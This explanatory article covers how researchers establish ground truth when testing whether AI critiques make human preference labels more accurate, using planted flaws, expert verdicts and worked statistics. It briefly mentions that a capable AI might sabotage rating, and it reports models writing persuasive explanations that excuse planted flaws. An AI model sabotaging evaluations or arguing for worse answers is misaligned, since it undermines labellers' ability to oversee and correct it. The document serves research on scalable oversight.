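# Establishing ground truth when measuring whether assisted preference labels are more accurate

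## What it means for an assisted label to be more accurate

A preference label is a judgement that one of two answers to the same request is better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect these labels from paid workers, called labellers, and use them to train the models to give answers people prefer. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), depends on labellers being able to tell which answer is better. That becomes harder as models take on longer and more technical tasks, so developers have begun to give labellers AI help, often a critique, which is a written comment that points out a supposed flaw in an answer. A label made with such help is an assisted label.

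To find out whether assistance makes labels more accurate, an experimenter has to know which answer in each pair is better, even for tasks that people find hard to judge. The reference, or ground truth, is whatever the experimenter scores the labels against. Researchers use four main kinds: errors deliberately inserted into an answer, expert verdicts, answer keys hidden from the labellers, and programs that check answers automatically.

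### From a label to a trained model

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses the usual notation, in which X is a request, Y₁ and Y₂ are two answers, and the label Z is 1 if the labeller prefers Y₁ and 0 otherwise. Since people differ, Z has a probability, the chance that a human evaluator prefers Y₁ given X. This definition does not involve correctness. The paper takes human preference as the standard, and counts an AI-made label as biased when its probabilities differ from the human ones. That standard is reasonable for judging the tone of a condolence letter, but for comparing two computer programs, one of which crashes, we also need Z\*, the label that a correct judgement would give. Accuracy is then the share of pairs on which Z = Z\*. The experimenter uses the reference as a stand-in for Z\*.

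Developers rarely train a chatbot on the labels directly. They first train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. Under the common Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a labeller prefers Y₁ is

P(Y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

and training adjusts the scores until they fit the labels as well as possible. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the sequence as OpenAI used it to train a model that writes critiques. They sampled several outputs for each input, had contractors rate them, trained a reward model to predict the contractors' rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to push the critic towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. By the last step no person is looking, and any habit of misjudgement in the labels is now part of the score.

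Random labelling mistakes do surprisingly little visible harm. For *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers trained reward models on a public set of preference labels after randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in some of the pairs. Swapping a tenth of the labels lowered pairwise accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and it took swapping between a sixth and a third of them to halve the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) defines pairwise accuracy as how often a reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, so it measures agreement with the labels. If labellers regularly prefer the more confident of two answers because it sounds confident, a reward model can learn to score confidence and still get excellent pairwise accuracy on labels with the same bias. Random mistakes partly cancel out but mistakes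 in a common direction do not, so it matters which kind AI help removes and which kind it adds.

### Why labellers miss flaws, and what a critique adds

The contractors McAleese and colleagues paid to review code reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of around fifty minutes on each example, and could run the code and consult manuals. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the AI critics did. After reading the reviews, the researchers named three causes, in order of importance: the contractors wrote fewer comments without AI help, they often lacked knowledge of the relevant software library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

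Critique assistance is meant to address all three by having labellers check flaws that a model has described, as well as look for their own. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state the underlying assumption that verifying a bug someone has described is easier than finding it. In their main experiment, labellers looked for flaws in summaries of a text. Those with assistance also saw up to eight model-written critiques, each with the model's estimate of how helpful it was, and could adopt and edit any of them. McAleese and colleagues instead pre-filled the contractor's review form with the critic's comments, which the contractor could keep, change, delete or add to.

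In both set-ups the person decides the final label, so a critique, good or bad, affects the label only if the person believes it. Critics sometimes report bugs that do not exist, and a labeller who believes such a report may reject the better answer after first judging it correctly.

### Four measurements, only one of them the label

Studies of critique assistance measure better evaluation in four ways: the number of flaws a labeller finds, the rating the labeller gives an answer, which of two answers the labeller chooses, and how much the labeller likes the critique. Only the choice between two answers is a preference label.

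Labellers tend to give lower ratings when they find more flaws. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, unassisted labellers found flaws in 54% of model-written summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they found flaws in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. Neither change necessarily affects which of two summaries a labeller prefers. If critiques lower every summary's rating by 0.7 points, the ranking stays the same. Preferences can even become less accurate as labellers find more flaws, for example when a critic lists three trivial faults in the better summary and overlooks the one serious error in the other. This is a real concern because the largest increase in that experiment was in minor flaws, though labellers also found more major and critical ones.

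Preference for a critique is an even less direct measure of label accuracy. McAleese and colleagues report that contractors preferred their trained critic's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring bugs. That figure is useful for building critics, but it concerns the quality of critiques, and the researchers caution that style affects such preferences. Contractors also tended to rate their own critiques more generously than independent raters did. The rating form therefore had separate questions on whether a critique caught a particular known bug, whether it missed any severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a bug that did not exist.

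The choice between answers has been the hardest of the four to improve. Saunders and colleagues first took the combined verdict of five unassisted labellers as ground truth and tested whether a critique would bring a single labeller closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while those written by the model produced a small one that was within the noise. Because the set-up needed so much labelling, the team dropped it and counted flaws instead. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that through most of their work they assume that catching more problems leads to better labels. When they did test the choice, by asking contractors which of two competition programs was correct, their critic did not help significantly. Showing that assistance helps labellers find more flaws is worthwhile, but showing that it also improves their labels requires separate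 evidence.

### Agreement among labellers

A panel of five labellers is appealing as a reference because it is cheap. Agreement among labellers is appealing as a measure of quality because it needs no reference, but it only sets an upper limit on their accuracy. If a pair has a right answer and two labellers disagree about it, exactly one of them is wrong. So when two labellers agree on a share *a* of the pairs, their average accuracy cannot exceed (1 + *a*)/2. For example, agreement of 60% caps accuracy at 80%. Agreement sets no lower limit, because labellers who always agree may always be wrong.

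AI help can raise agreement between labellers without making them more accurate, because it shows them all the same text. Suppose three labellers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time. Any two of them agree on 58% of pairs, and their majority vote is right on 78.4%. If all three instead follow the same critique, and it is right 70% of the time, their agreement rises to 100%. Each labeller is still right 70% of the time, but the majority vote's accuracy falls to 70%.

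Voting does improve accuracy, and that benefit would be lost here. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), unassisted raters checked sentences from a chatbot for factual accuracy. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a very small example of the convergence. Four people who saw the same AI critique of a conference submission rated the submission 5, 5, 5 and 6, against original ratings of 3, 6, 6 and 8, so the spread shrank from five points to one. Four people are too few to show much, and since nobody knows the right rating, the ratings could have converged towards it or away from it.

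### People alone, AI alone, people with AI

A full experiment has three arms. People judge the items without help, the AI judges them by itself, and people of the same kind judge them with the AI's help. Uplift is the accuracy of people with AI minus that of people alone. Complementarity is a stronger claim, that people with AI beat both people alone and AI alone. The difference matters in practice. If the assisted labellers only match the AI, a developer could have had labels of the same accuracy without paying anyone to read the answers. (There are other reasons to keep people involved. Jain and colleagues mention the possibility that a capable AI might sabotage the rating.)

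On average, AI help produces uplift but not complementarity. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis covering many kinds of task, calls these "augmentation" and "synergy" and finds only augmentation. An update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), reaches the same result with newer systems. Across 1,955 measured effects, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Across the 171 effects for which the AI's solo performance was also available, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely between studies, and few of the tasks may resemble preference labelling, but it would be odd to assume complementarity for labels without measuring it.

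Complementarity is missing mostly because assistance corrects people's errors on questions the AI already gets right, and does less to correct the AI's own errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people on 191 questions on which an AI model was least confident. Showing them the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so assisted people beat it by 0.6 points, or about one question. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not statistically significant.

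Over-reliance means accepting the assistant's view when it is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warned that a persuasive explanation might lead raters to defer every time, which would defeat the purpose of having them. Measuring over-reliance requires an unassisted arm, because a rater who errs along with the assistant might have erred anyway. Jain and colleagues therefore test whether assisted raters make more mistakes than unassisted raters on the items the assistant gets wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting the assistant's view when it is right, and they measure it by how often raters stay wrong on the items the assistant gets right.

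Over-reliance can grow while overall accuracy improves. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, split human accuracy by whether the AI gets the item right:

human accuracy = q₁ · P(AI right) + q₀ · P(AI wrong),

where q₁ and q₀ are the shares that people get right in each case. They collected judgements on 3,957 items, of which 800 were preference pairs and the rest other tasks such as fact questions and spotting deception. In one form of help, the model split the task into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about. The model, Gemini, was right by itself on 63.4% of items. With help, people did 11.5 points better on those and 14.4 points worse on the remaining 36.6%. The sum is 0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4, a net gain of 2.0 points, from 62.5% to 64.5%. Anyone who saw only the last two figures would take the help for a modest success.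 On the items where human judgement could have corrected the model, the share that people got right had dropped from 36.2% to 21.8%.

### A worked example

Suppose unassisted labellers choose the better answer in 120 of 200 pairs, an accuracy of 60%. With critiques, labellers correct 30 of the 80 wrong choices but switch to the worse answer in 10 of the 120 pairs that had been labelled correctly.

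| | Right with help | Wrong with help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without help | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Wrong without help | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Accuracy is now 140 out of 200, or 70%. The ten-point uplift comes from the 30 labels the help corrected minus the 10 it spoiled, or (30 − 10)/200. The uplift would be the same if the help had corrected 20 labels and spoiled none, or corrected 60 and spoiled 40, but these would be very different tools. Spoiling 40 labels would lose a third of the 120 labels people had got right, and if the critic misleads people in the same way each time, the reward model will learn the pattern. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones.

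Researchers can count the labels that assistance corrected and those it spoiled only if the same pairs appear in both conditions. Using the same pairs also prevents a difference in difficulty from being mistaken for an effect of assistance, and it can make the estimate more precise. For *b* corrected and *c* spoiled labels among *n* pairs, the standard error of the uplift is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. With 30 corrected and 10 spoiled labels among 200 pairs, the standard error is 3.1 points and the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 16 points. Two separate sets of 200 pairs would give a standard error of 4.7 points and an interval from about 1 to 19.

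Labellers should be new to the pairs they judge. A labeller who judges a pair unaided and then again with a critique gets a second look as well as the critique, and may remember the first verdict and stick to it. Saunders and colleagues gave each of their six conditions (three kinds of summary, with and without critiques) to a different labeller, and reassigned the task if that person had seen the text before. Running one condition after the other is risky even with new items. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, unassisted raters from the same pool improved from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first wave and the last, apparently through practice. If the last wave had used an assistant that did nothing, the assistant would have appeared to add 7.6 points.

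If different people give the assisted and unassisted labels, they will disagree on some pairs even without assistance, so part of the 30 and part of the 10 may be ordinary disagreement. Comparing a second unassisted group with the first shows how much. McAleese and colleagues made a similar comparison using ChatGPT training answers that a first labeller had rated flawless. Where their critic reported a problem, contractors who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second contractor re-rated flawless answers without a critique, this happened in 6% of cases. The two sets of answers may not be quite alike, because the 24% figure covers only answers the critic had already picked out as suspicious. There was also no reference to show whether the lower ratings were right.

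Bookkeeping problems can also produce an apparent uplift. Shi and colleagues found that on one dataset they had about 7.3 responses per question without help and about 3.2 with it. Larger panels vote more accurately, and the difference in panel size alone had reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On another dataset, their software had thrown out 25.8% of the unassisted answers for bad formatting but only 0.08% of those given with one form of help, which accounted for most of that help's apparent advantage. They corrected both problems, but they could not establish that participants were randomly assigned to conditions, so they call their comparisons observational.

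Every number in the 200-pair table relies on the reference being correct. Errors in the reference can hide a benefit or make one appear where there is none. The meaning of the uplift also depends on where the reference comes from.

| Reference | Who or what settles the right answer | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | The person or model that put the error in | Does help make labellers more likely to notice an error that is known to be there? |
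| Expert verdict | Specialists who examine the answers | Does help bring labellers closer to what specialists would decide? |
| Withheld answer key | A key that experts or researchers fixed in advance (the basis of "sandwiching" experiments) | Can people who lack the knowledge reach answers that others already know to be right? |
| Program's check | Software tests or a proof checker | Does help make labellers more likely to choose the answer that passes? |

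## Experiments with flaws planted on purpose

In a planted-flaw experiment, someone adds an error to an answer and records what it is, so the experimenter knows the error is there. Other people then review the answer, some with AI help and some without. The experimenter measures each group's recall, which is the share of planted flaws its reviewers find. Whoever scores the reviews has a record of the flaw and doesn't need to be able to find it, so the design suits tasks that even good reviewers find hard.

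Planting also lets the experimenter choose how many flaws to include. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who checked court filings in debt cases alone with people who had an AI assistant. The assisted reviewers were more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time. But so few filings had defects that some apparent changes in recall were due to only one or two cases.

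### Why the flaw has to be on record

In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, labellers who saw model-written critiques reported more flaws in summaries. This could mean that labellers became more thorough or more gullible. A labeller who sees eight critiques may accept some that are wrong, and each wrong critique they accept raises the count.

To tell these apart, the researchers included summaries with a known flaw. After writing an honest summary of some aspect of a passage, a labeller wrote a second one intended to mislead. The researchers asked for summaries that were clearly wrong but would take a reader a long time to recognise as wrong. A summary might contradict something the passage only implied, or leave out an important but easily overlooked detail. The labeller then described the flaw in an "intended critique". Each misleading summary usually had only one, because the flaw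 had to be hard to spot.

Other labellers reviewed the misleading summary with or without the model's critiques. The writer then read their reviews and marked whether any comment covered the intended critique and whether each comment was valid.

| Reviews of misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that found the intended flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Comments the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
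| Valid comments per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid comments that raised a new point, per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The ± figures are one standard error. If we treat the two groups as independent, the 18-point gain in finding the intended flaw has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32 points. Help very probably worked, but the experiment was too small to measure the gain precisely. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the intended flaws, which the writers had tried to make severe. The increase in new points is too small to distinguish from chance.

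The valid share of comments barely moved, which is fairly good evidence against gullibility, but labellers still made more mistakes with help. Dividing the number of valid comments by the valid share gives about 0.85 comments per summary without help and 1.35 with it. Of these, about 0.23 and 0.39 per summary were invalid, so invalid comments rose by around 70%, roughly in step with valid ones. This does little damage on a misleading summary, which deserves a low rating anyway. Invalid comments are a greater danger to sound summaries, but the writers' check covered only the misleading ones.

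Each misleading summary was paired with an honest one by the same writer, which gave the researchers a gold label for which was better. They used these pairs to test the model rather than people. One method used the model's direct estimate of whether a summary had any flaw. Another had the model write several critiques of the summary and used its helpfulness score for the best one. The second method improved as the model wrote more critiques, but it never picked out the honest summary as reliably as the first. The model could apparently detect some misleading summaries but not explain the problem in a critique, and a labeller who depends on critiques gets no help with those. Asking labellers to choose between the same summaries, with and without critiques, would have directly measured the accuracy of assisted preference labels.

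### Making bugs that are hard to catch

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues used planted flaws on a larger scale, both to test and to train CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that wrote comments on code. In a process OpenAI called "tampering", a contractor inserted one or more subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had just caught it in code review.

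The researchers had contractors insert bugs into ChatGPT's code because much of the original code contained no serious bug. Even when it did, contractors might not notice that a critique had missed the bug, and they struggled to check critiques that made obscure claims. A contractor who has just inserted a bug can easily see whether a critique mentions it.

Contractors could run a critic on the altered code, and OpenAI asked them to check that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each attempt, the bug passes this check with probability 1 − *p*³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes in 87.5% of cases, and one that it catches 90% of the time passes in 27%. The rule therefore mostly excludes bugs that the critic would almost never miss. OpenAI did not enforce it strictly, but the researchers report that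 it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both to them and to the critics.

If anything, this selection favoured the human reviewers, because contractors preferred bugs that an AI sometimes missed and nobody removed bugs for being easy for people. The reviewers still did worse. CriticGPT had the advantage of being trained on bugs planted by the same pool of contractors, but ordinary ChatGPT also beat the reviewers without that training. The catch rates themselves are harder to interpret because they depend on how difficult the contractors made the bugs.

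An edited program might also contain a giveaway, such as a change of style, that shows where the bug is. To check, the researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers did poorly and larger ones gradually better, which suggests there was no simple giveaway. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug around 54% of the time, so they were evidently using something other than the signals the classifier had learned.

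A reviewer's ability to catch an error also depends on whether the answer contains enough information to reveal it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI code review on planted bugs that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular industry, such as dividing an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days when the convention is to count the actual days. Detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug. One function interpolated interest rates linearly where the convention was log-linear, and the code contained nothing that would reveal the error. In all five runs, the AI reviewer objected to an assumption about sorting and then declared the function correct. An experiment that planted errors like this one would find no benefit to labellers from critiques, while one that planted errors in plain arithmetic might find a large benefit.

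### Scoring a critique against a known bug

McAleese and colleagues showed contractors four critiques of the same code side by side, along with the description of the bug. The contractors did not know who or what had written each critique, and in the evaluations nobody rated their own. They rated critique-bug inclusion, meaning whether each critique pointed out the described bug, on a scale from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included).

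Contractors rated nitpicks and invented bugs separately because a single overall score would not distinguish between very different critiques. For example, one critique might correctly describe a serious bug but add a false claim, while another might contain nothing false but mention only two trivial faults. Raters can reasonably disagree about which is better overall, but they should agree on which one mentions the serious bug.

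They did agree more on that question than on whether a critique was complete or contained nitpicks. When contractors compared the overall quality of two critiques of ordinary low-rated ChatGPT code, they often disagreed. They agreed significantly more when the code had an inserted bug and came with a description of it. This also appears to have improved the training data. Critics that OpenAI trained without any altered code did much worse in its automated tests, and the researchers suspect that noisier ratings were the cause. High agreement shows that the description was clear enough to apply consistently, but it doesn't independently confirm that the bug was serious, since every rater got the description from the person who inserted the bug.

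On the planted bugs, contractors preferred the AI critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time. By a rough extrapolation, training the critic on planted bugs increased the number it caught by as much as using about 30 times the pre-training compute would have. Neither result measures how many planted bugs people would catch with the AI's help, because the AI and the people worked separately.

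### Recall against false alarms

A critic can catch more planted bugs just by listing more suspected problems. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and that models which reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. A catch rate therefore means little unless we also know the number of false alarms.

The record of planted flaws is not enough to measure precision, the share of a critic's reports that are real errors. A reported problem that nobody planted may be a false alarm or an error that was already there, so someone has to check it. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measures recall and precision separately for an AI checker of research papers. The checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted, which is its recall. To measure precision, people examined all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 randomly chosen papers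 and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. Any errors these people made affect only the precision figure, because recall was calculated from the record of inserted mistakes.

OpenAI built a way to adjust the balance. The critic has to start each comment by quoting a piece of the code. It writes four continuations, a reward model picks the best two, and the critic extends those with further comments. Four rounds of this produce 28 candidate critiques, and the program selects the one with the highest value of

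reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages.

The larger λ is, the more it favours long critiques, which find more bugs but also make more spurious claims. By varying λ, the researchers could measure how many more spurious claims came with each increase in bugs found.

They did not know which setting would produce the best labels, because testing each one would have required a separate round of labelling and training, which was too expensive. Saunders and colleagues had faced a simpler version of this choice when deciding how many critiques to show. In an early trial, labellers reported 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. They took about 6.3 minutes with eight critiques, no longer than without help. However, the reported flaws were not checked for validity, so the raw counts favour the longer list whether or not it is better.

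Later work at OpenAI put precision first. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automated reviewer for programmers who use Codex, the company's coding agent. They accepted slightly lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. Their rule weighs the expected benefit of a comment against its costs. If *p* is the probability that the comment is right, *S* the saving when it is, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the damage from a false alarm, the value of showing the comment is

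*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

This is positive when *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). Suppose a correct comment saves 10 units and takes 1 unit to check. If a false alarm causes a further loss of 2 units, the comment is worth showing when it has more than a 25% chance of being right. If the further loss is 10 units, the threshold rises to 55%.

Trębacz and colleagues want the opposite balance for automated checks during training, where missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. Assisted labelling has features of both situations, because the labels are training data but a person reads every comment and may believe a false one. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs. Spoiling a correct label does about as much harm as correcting a wrong one does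 good. If labellers believed invented bugs as readily as real ones, *S* and *F* would be about equal, and a comment would need to be right more than half the time to be worth showing. Labellers who are good at dismissing false alarms could work with a critic that comments more often.

These quantities are hard to measure without planted flaws. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments, but a programmer can act on a bad comment or ignore a good one. Trębacz and colleagues measured the reviewer's recall on issues that people had already confirmed, but they point out that this test cannot show whether a new problem the reviewer raises is real.

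### People and the critic together

McAleese and colleagues tested people working with CriticGPT on bugs that an earlier contractor had found in ChatGPT's code, not on inserted bugs. Contractors most often kept the critic's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Other contractors then rated the resulting reviews.

| Reviewer | Thoroughness | Nitpicks and invented bugs |
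|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Similar to the team | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | Much higher than a contractor alone | Between the other two |

People with the critic were more thorough than people alone and raised fewer false alarms than the critic alone. No setting of λ gave the critic alone as good a combination of thoroughness and few false alarms. This form of complementarity fits how the contractors worked, since deleting bad comments reduces false alarms but doesn't increase the number of bugs found.

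The overall preference ratings show less of an advantage. Raters preferred the team's reviews to an unassisted contractor's in 60.4% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to the contractor's in 63%. The margins of error overlap, so adding a person did not clearly make the reviews more appealing. OpenAI summarised the 60.4% figure by saying that people with CriticGPT's help outperform those without it 60% of the time, but the figure only measures which written review raters preferred.

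The misleading summaries are therefore the more direct evidence that critiques help people find planted flaws. But Saunders and colleagues don't report how often the model's critiques included the intended flaw. If they included it far more than 45% of the time, labellers were rejecting correct critiques. If the rate was close to 45%, labellers may have done little more than pass the critiques on. Most of the comments that assisted labellers submitted came from the model, and labellers edited only 15.3% of the model's comments they used.

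### When a planted flaw may not be a flaw

Both OpenAI experiments rely largely on the judgment of the person who planted the error to establish that it is real and serious. That is reasonable when the error makes a program give the wrong output, but in subtler work, a change meant to make an answer worse may just make it different.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, as part of a study of whether AI models can recognise a badly designed machine-learning experiment. The researchers' software took a real experiment from a paper at a leading conference and rewrote it as a proposal, typically of about 1,050 words. It then planned a specific flaw and introduced it with an edit that changed a median of 2% of the text. An edit might give one of the competing methods more tuning than the others, or let a model train on data meant for testing it.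 Automated checks rejected a pair of original and edited proposals if the edited version matched another experiment in the paper, if the flaw was impossible to see without reading the paper, or if the wording gave the flaw away. The researchers also dropped pairs that a panel of models found easy, which left 1,858.

The correct choice in each pair is the original design. The original doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the altered version is worse. Each pair is therefore a preference question with a gold label, whereas two designs from different researchers would be very hard to rank.

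People with graduate-level training in machine learning then audited a sample. Each reviewer first saw the two designs in random order, with the differences highlighted, and chose the sounder one or marked the comparison as unclear. After answering, the reviewer learned which design was the original and what the intended flaw was, and judged whether the flaw was real and consequential. This order let reviewers form their own judgement before they read the official explanation, which might have persuaded them. Because reviewers knew that one design in every pair had a planted flaw, the first stage does not measure how well experts find such flaws in ordinary work.

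Reviewers confirmed the flaw in 166 of 210 pairs, or 79%. The sample overrepresented difficult pairs, and the results varied with difficulty.

| Of three strong models, how many chose correctly in both orders | Pairs reviewed | Flaw confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 66% |
| One | 43 | 74% |
| Two | 47 | 94% |
| All three | 41 | 93% |

After weighting these rates to match the whole benchmark, the researchers estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%. In most of the rejected cases, the reviewer accepted that the edit changed the method but not that it clearly made the experiment worse. Only one person reviewed each pair, so some of these judgments may be wrong.

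The doubtful labels are most common where the models fail. Of the 290 pairs that none of the three models solved, about a third probably have no clear right answer. Selecting for flaws that an AI misses therefore also selects for flaws that may not be real. OpenAI checked that a critic sometimes missed each bug, which could have had the same effect. The risk is probably smaller there, because bugs in code are easier to confirm and a more experienced contractor checked some of the rating tasks.

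*Tampered ML* tested only AI models on detection. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got credit only if it chose the original both times. Guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5, also from Anthropic, scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined 7.8% of the set, and counting those as errors lowers its score to 73.5%. Reversing the order makes a large difference for some models. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single presentations but in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

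Models were less accurate when they could not compare the two designs. In a test on 1,000 pairs, they scored each design separately, and a pair counted as correct if the original got the higher score. Opus 5 got 68.8% of pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model's accuracy was 4 to 19 points lower than when it was shown both designs together in a single presentation. Seeing the sound version alongside the flawed one evidently makes the flaw easier to spot, but a labeller comparing two independently written answers has no flawless copy of either answer to check against.

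A model used as a critic could mislead labellers even when it is able to identify the flaw. Ebadian and colleagues looked at cases where a model chose correctly in one order but chose the flawed design when the order was reversed. In 85.5% of these cases, the explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw and why it mattered. In the explanations they read for wrong choices, models sometimes excused the flaw as standard practice, or praised the altered design for being more specific or more open about its methods. A labeller who read such an explanation would get a plausible argument for the worse answer. Telling models that one of the designs contained a flaw improved their accuracy, and naming the type of flaw improved it further.

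No one in *Tampered ML* judged the designs with AI help, so it does not estimate uplift. Its pairs would suit a test of uplift well, because labellers could make an actual preference judgement with and without critiques, and the researchers have already estimated how many of the gold labels are wrong.

### Errors planted in the help

An experimenter can also plant errors in the assistant's output to test whether people notice when the assistant is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a study in which researchers deliberately made some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos wrong, then had experts check the ratings. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct ratings, so they could tell good ratings from bad to some extent, but they missed more than half of the errors.

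The experts could also revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They revised 17% of them where the AI was right and 21% where it was wrong, so they changed their ratings about as often either way, even though they could often tell whether it was right. If researchers planted false critiques in a preference-labelling task, they would need to record both whether labellers rejected the critique and which answer they then chose.

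## Whether planted flaws stand in for natural ones

A developer needs labellers to find natural flaws, the errors a model makes without being asked to. AI help that works on planted flaws may work better or worse on natural ones.

### Inserted bugs and bugs that people had caught

McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on code with inserted bugs and on code with natural ones. The second set came from ChatGPT's ordinary training data and consisted of code that a contractor had rated poorly and identified a clear problem in. Raters judged the inserted bugs to be more severe on average. The inserted bugs were also harder to catch, since raters less often judged the contractors' own reviews of that code to be comprehensive.

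Contractors also preferred AI critiques to human ones less often on bugs that people had caught (63% of comparisons) than on inserted bugs (more than 80%).

Most of CriticGPT's training code had inserted bugs, and the critic also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. Without the search for longer critiques, it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs that people had caught. This was partly because CriticGPT made fewer and more precise comments, and because ChatGPT had received more training. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on those bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. So the training did carry over to natural errors, but with gaps. A test made up only of inserted bugs would have hidden the gaps, because the types of error CriticGPT had learned to leave out would hardly have appeared in it.

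It would be wrong to conclude that inserted bugs are harder than natural bugs in general. The natural bugs in this comparison are the ones a contractor had already caught, so the hardest are missing. Suppose half of a model's natural flaws are easy and half are hard, and reviewers catch 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Their true recall is 50%. But four-fifths of the flaws they catch are easy, and if an experimenter uses those flaws as a test set, a second group of equally good reviewers will find

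0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.

Suppose AI help raises the catch rate to 85% for easy flaws and 50% for hard ones. True recall rises 17.5 points, from 50% to 67.5%, but recall on the test set rises only 10 points, from 68% to 78%. A test set of caught flaws therefore overstates how well unassisted people do and understates any help that works mainly on hard flaws.

Software researchers have the same difficulty when they collect real bugs. For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes and kept the 357 that had an existing test exposing the bug and a fix they could separate from other changes. Every bug in their collection is one that somebody noticed, repaired and wrote a test for. The developers of LAVA, a program that inserts bugs into software automatically, gave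 this as a reason for making new bugs. According to R&D World, a trade magazine, existing tools caught known vulnerabilities so easily that including those vulnerabilities would have skewed the results, but the tools detected 2% of the bugs LAVA created.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Testers have planted errors in programs since the 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed it as a way to estimate how many real errors were left. In this method, called error seeding, someone adds *S* errors to a program. The testers then find *D*ₛ of the seeded errors and *D*ₙ natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers have found the same share of each, and the total number of natural errors is

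*N* = *D*ₙ × *S* / *D*ₛ.

Suppose reviewers find 15 of 20 seeded errors and 30 natural ones. They have found 75% of the seeded errors, so the estimate is 30 / 0.75 = 40 natural errors, of which 10 remain. But if the reviewers catch only half of the natural errors, there are 30 / 0.5 = 60, and 30 remain. The reviewers' results are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them that the estimate of remaining errors is too low by a factor of three.

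Chance adds to the uncertainty, because finding 15 of 20 seeded errors is compatible with a true catch rate from about 53% to 89%. Even if seeded and natural errors are equally hard to find, about 4 to 26 natural errors could remain.

A textbook chapter, *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), compares planting errors to tagging fish. Biologists can estimate how many chub live in a lake by tagging some and checking what share of the chub caught later have tags. They can't use those tags to estimate the number of trout unless trout are as easy to catch as chub. Biologists could tag some trout too, but testers can't tag undiscovered natural errors, because they would have to discover them first. The chapter calls the necessary assumptions "troubling" and advises against putting much confidence in the estimate.

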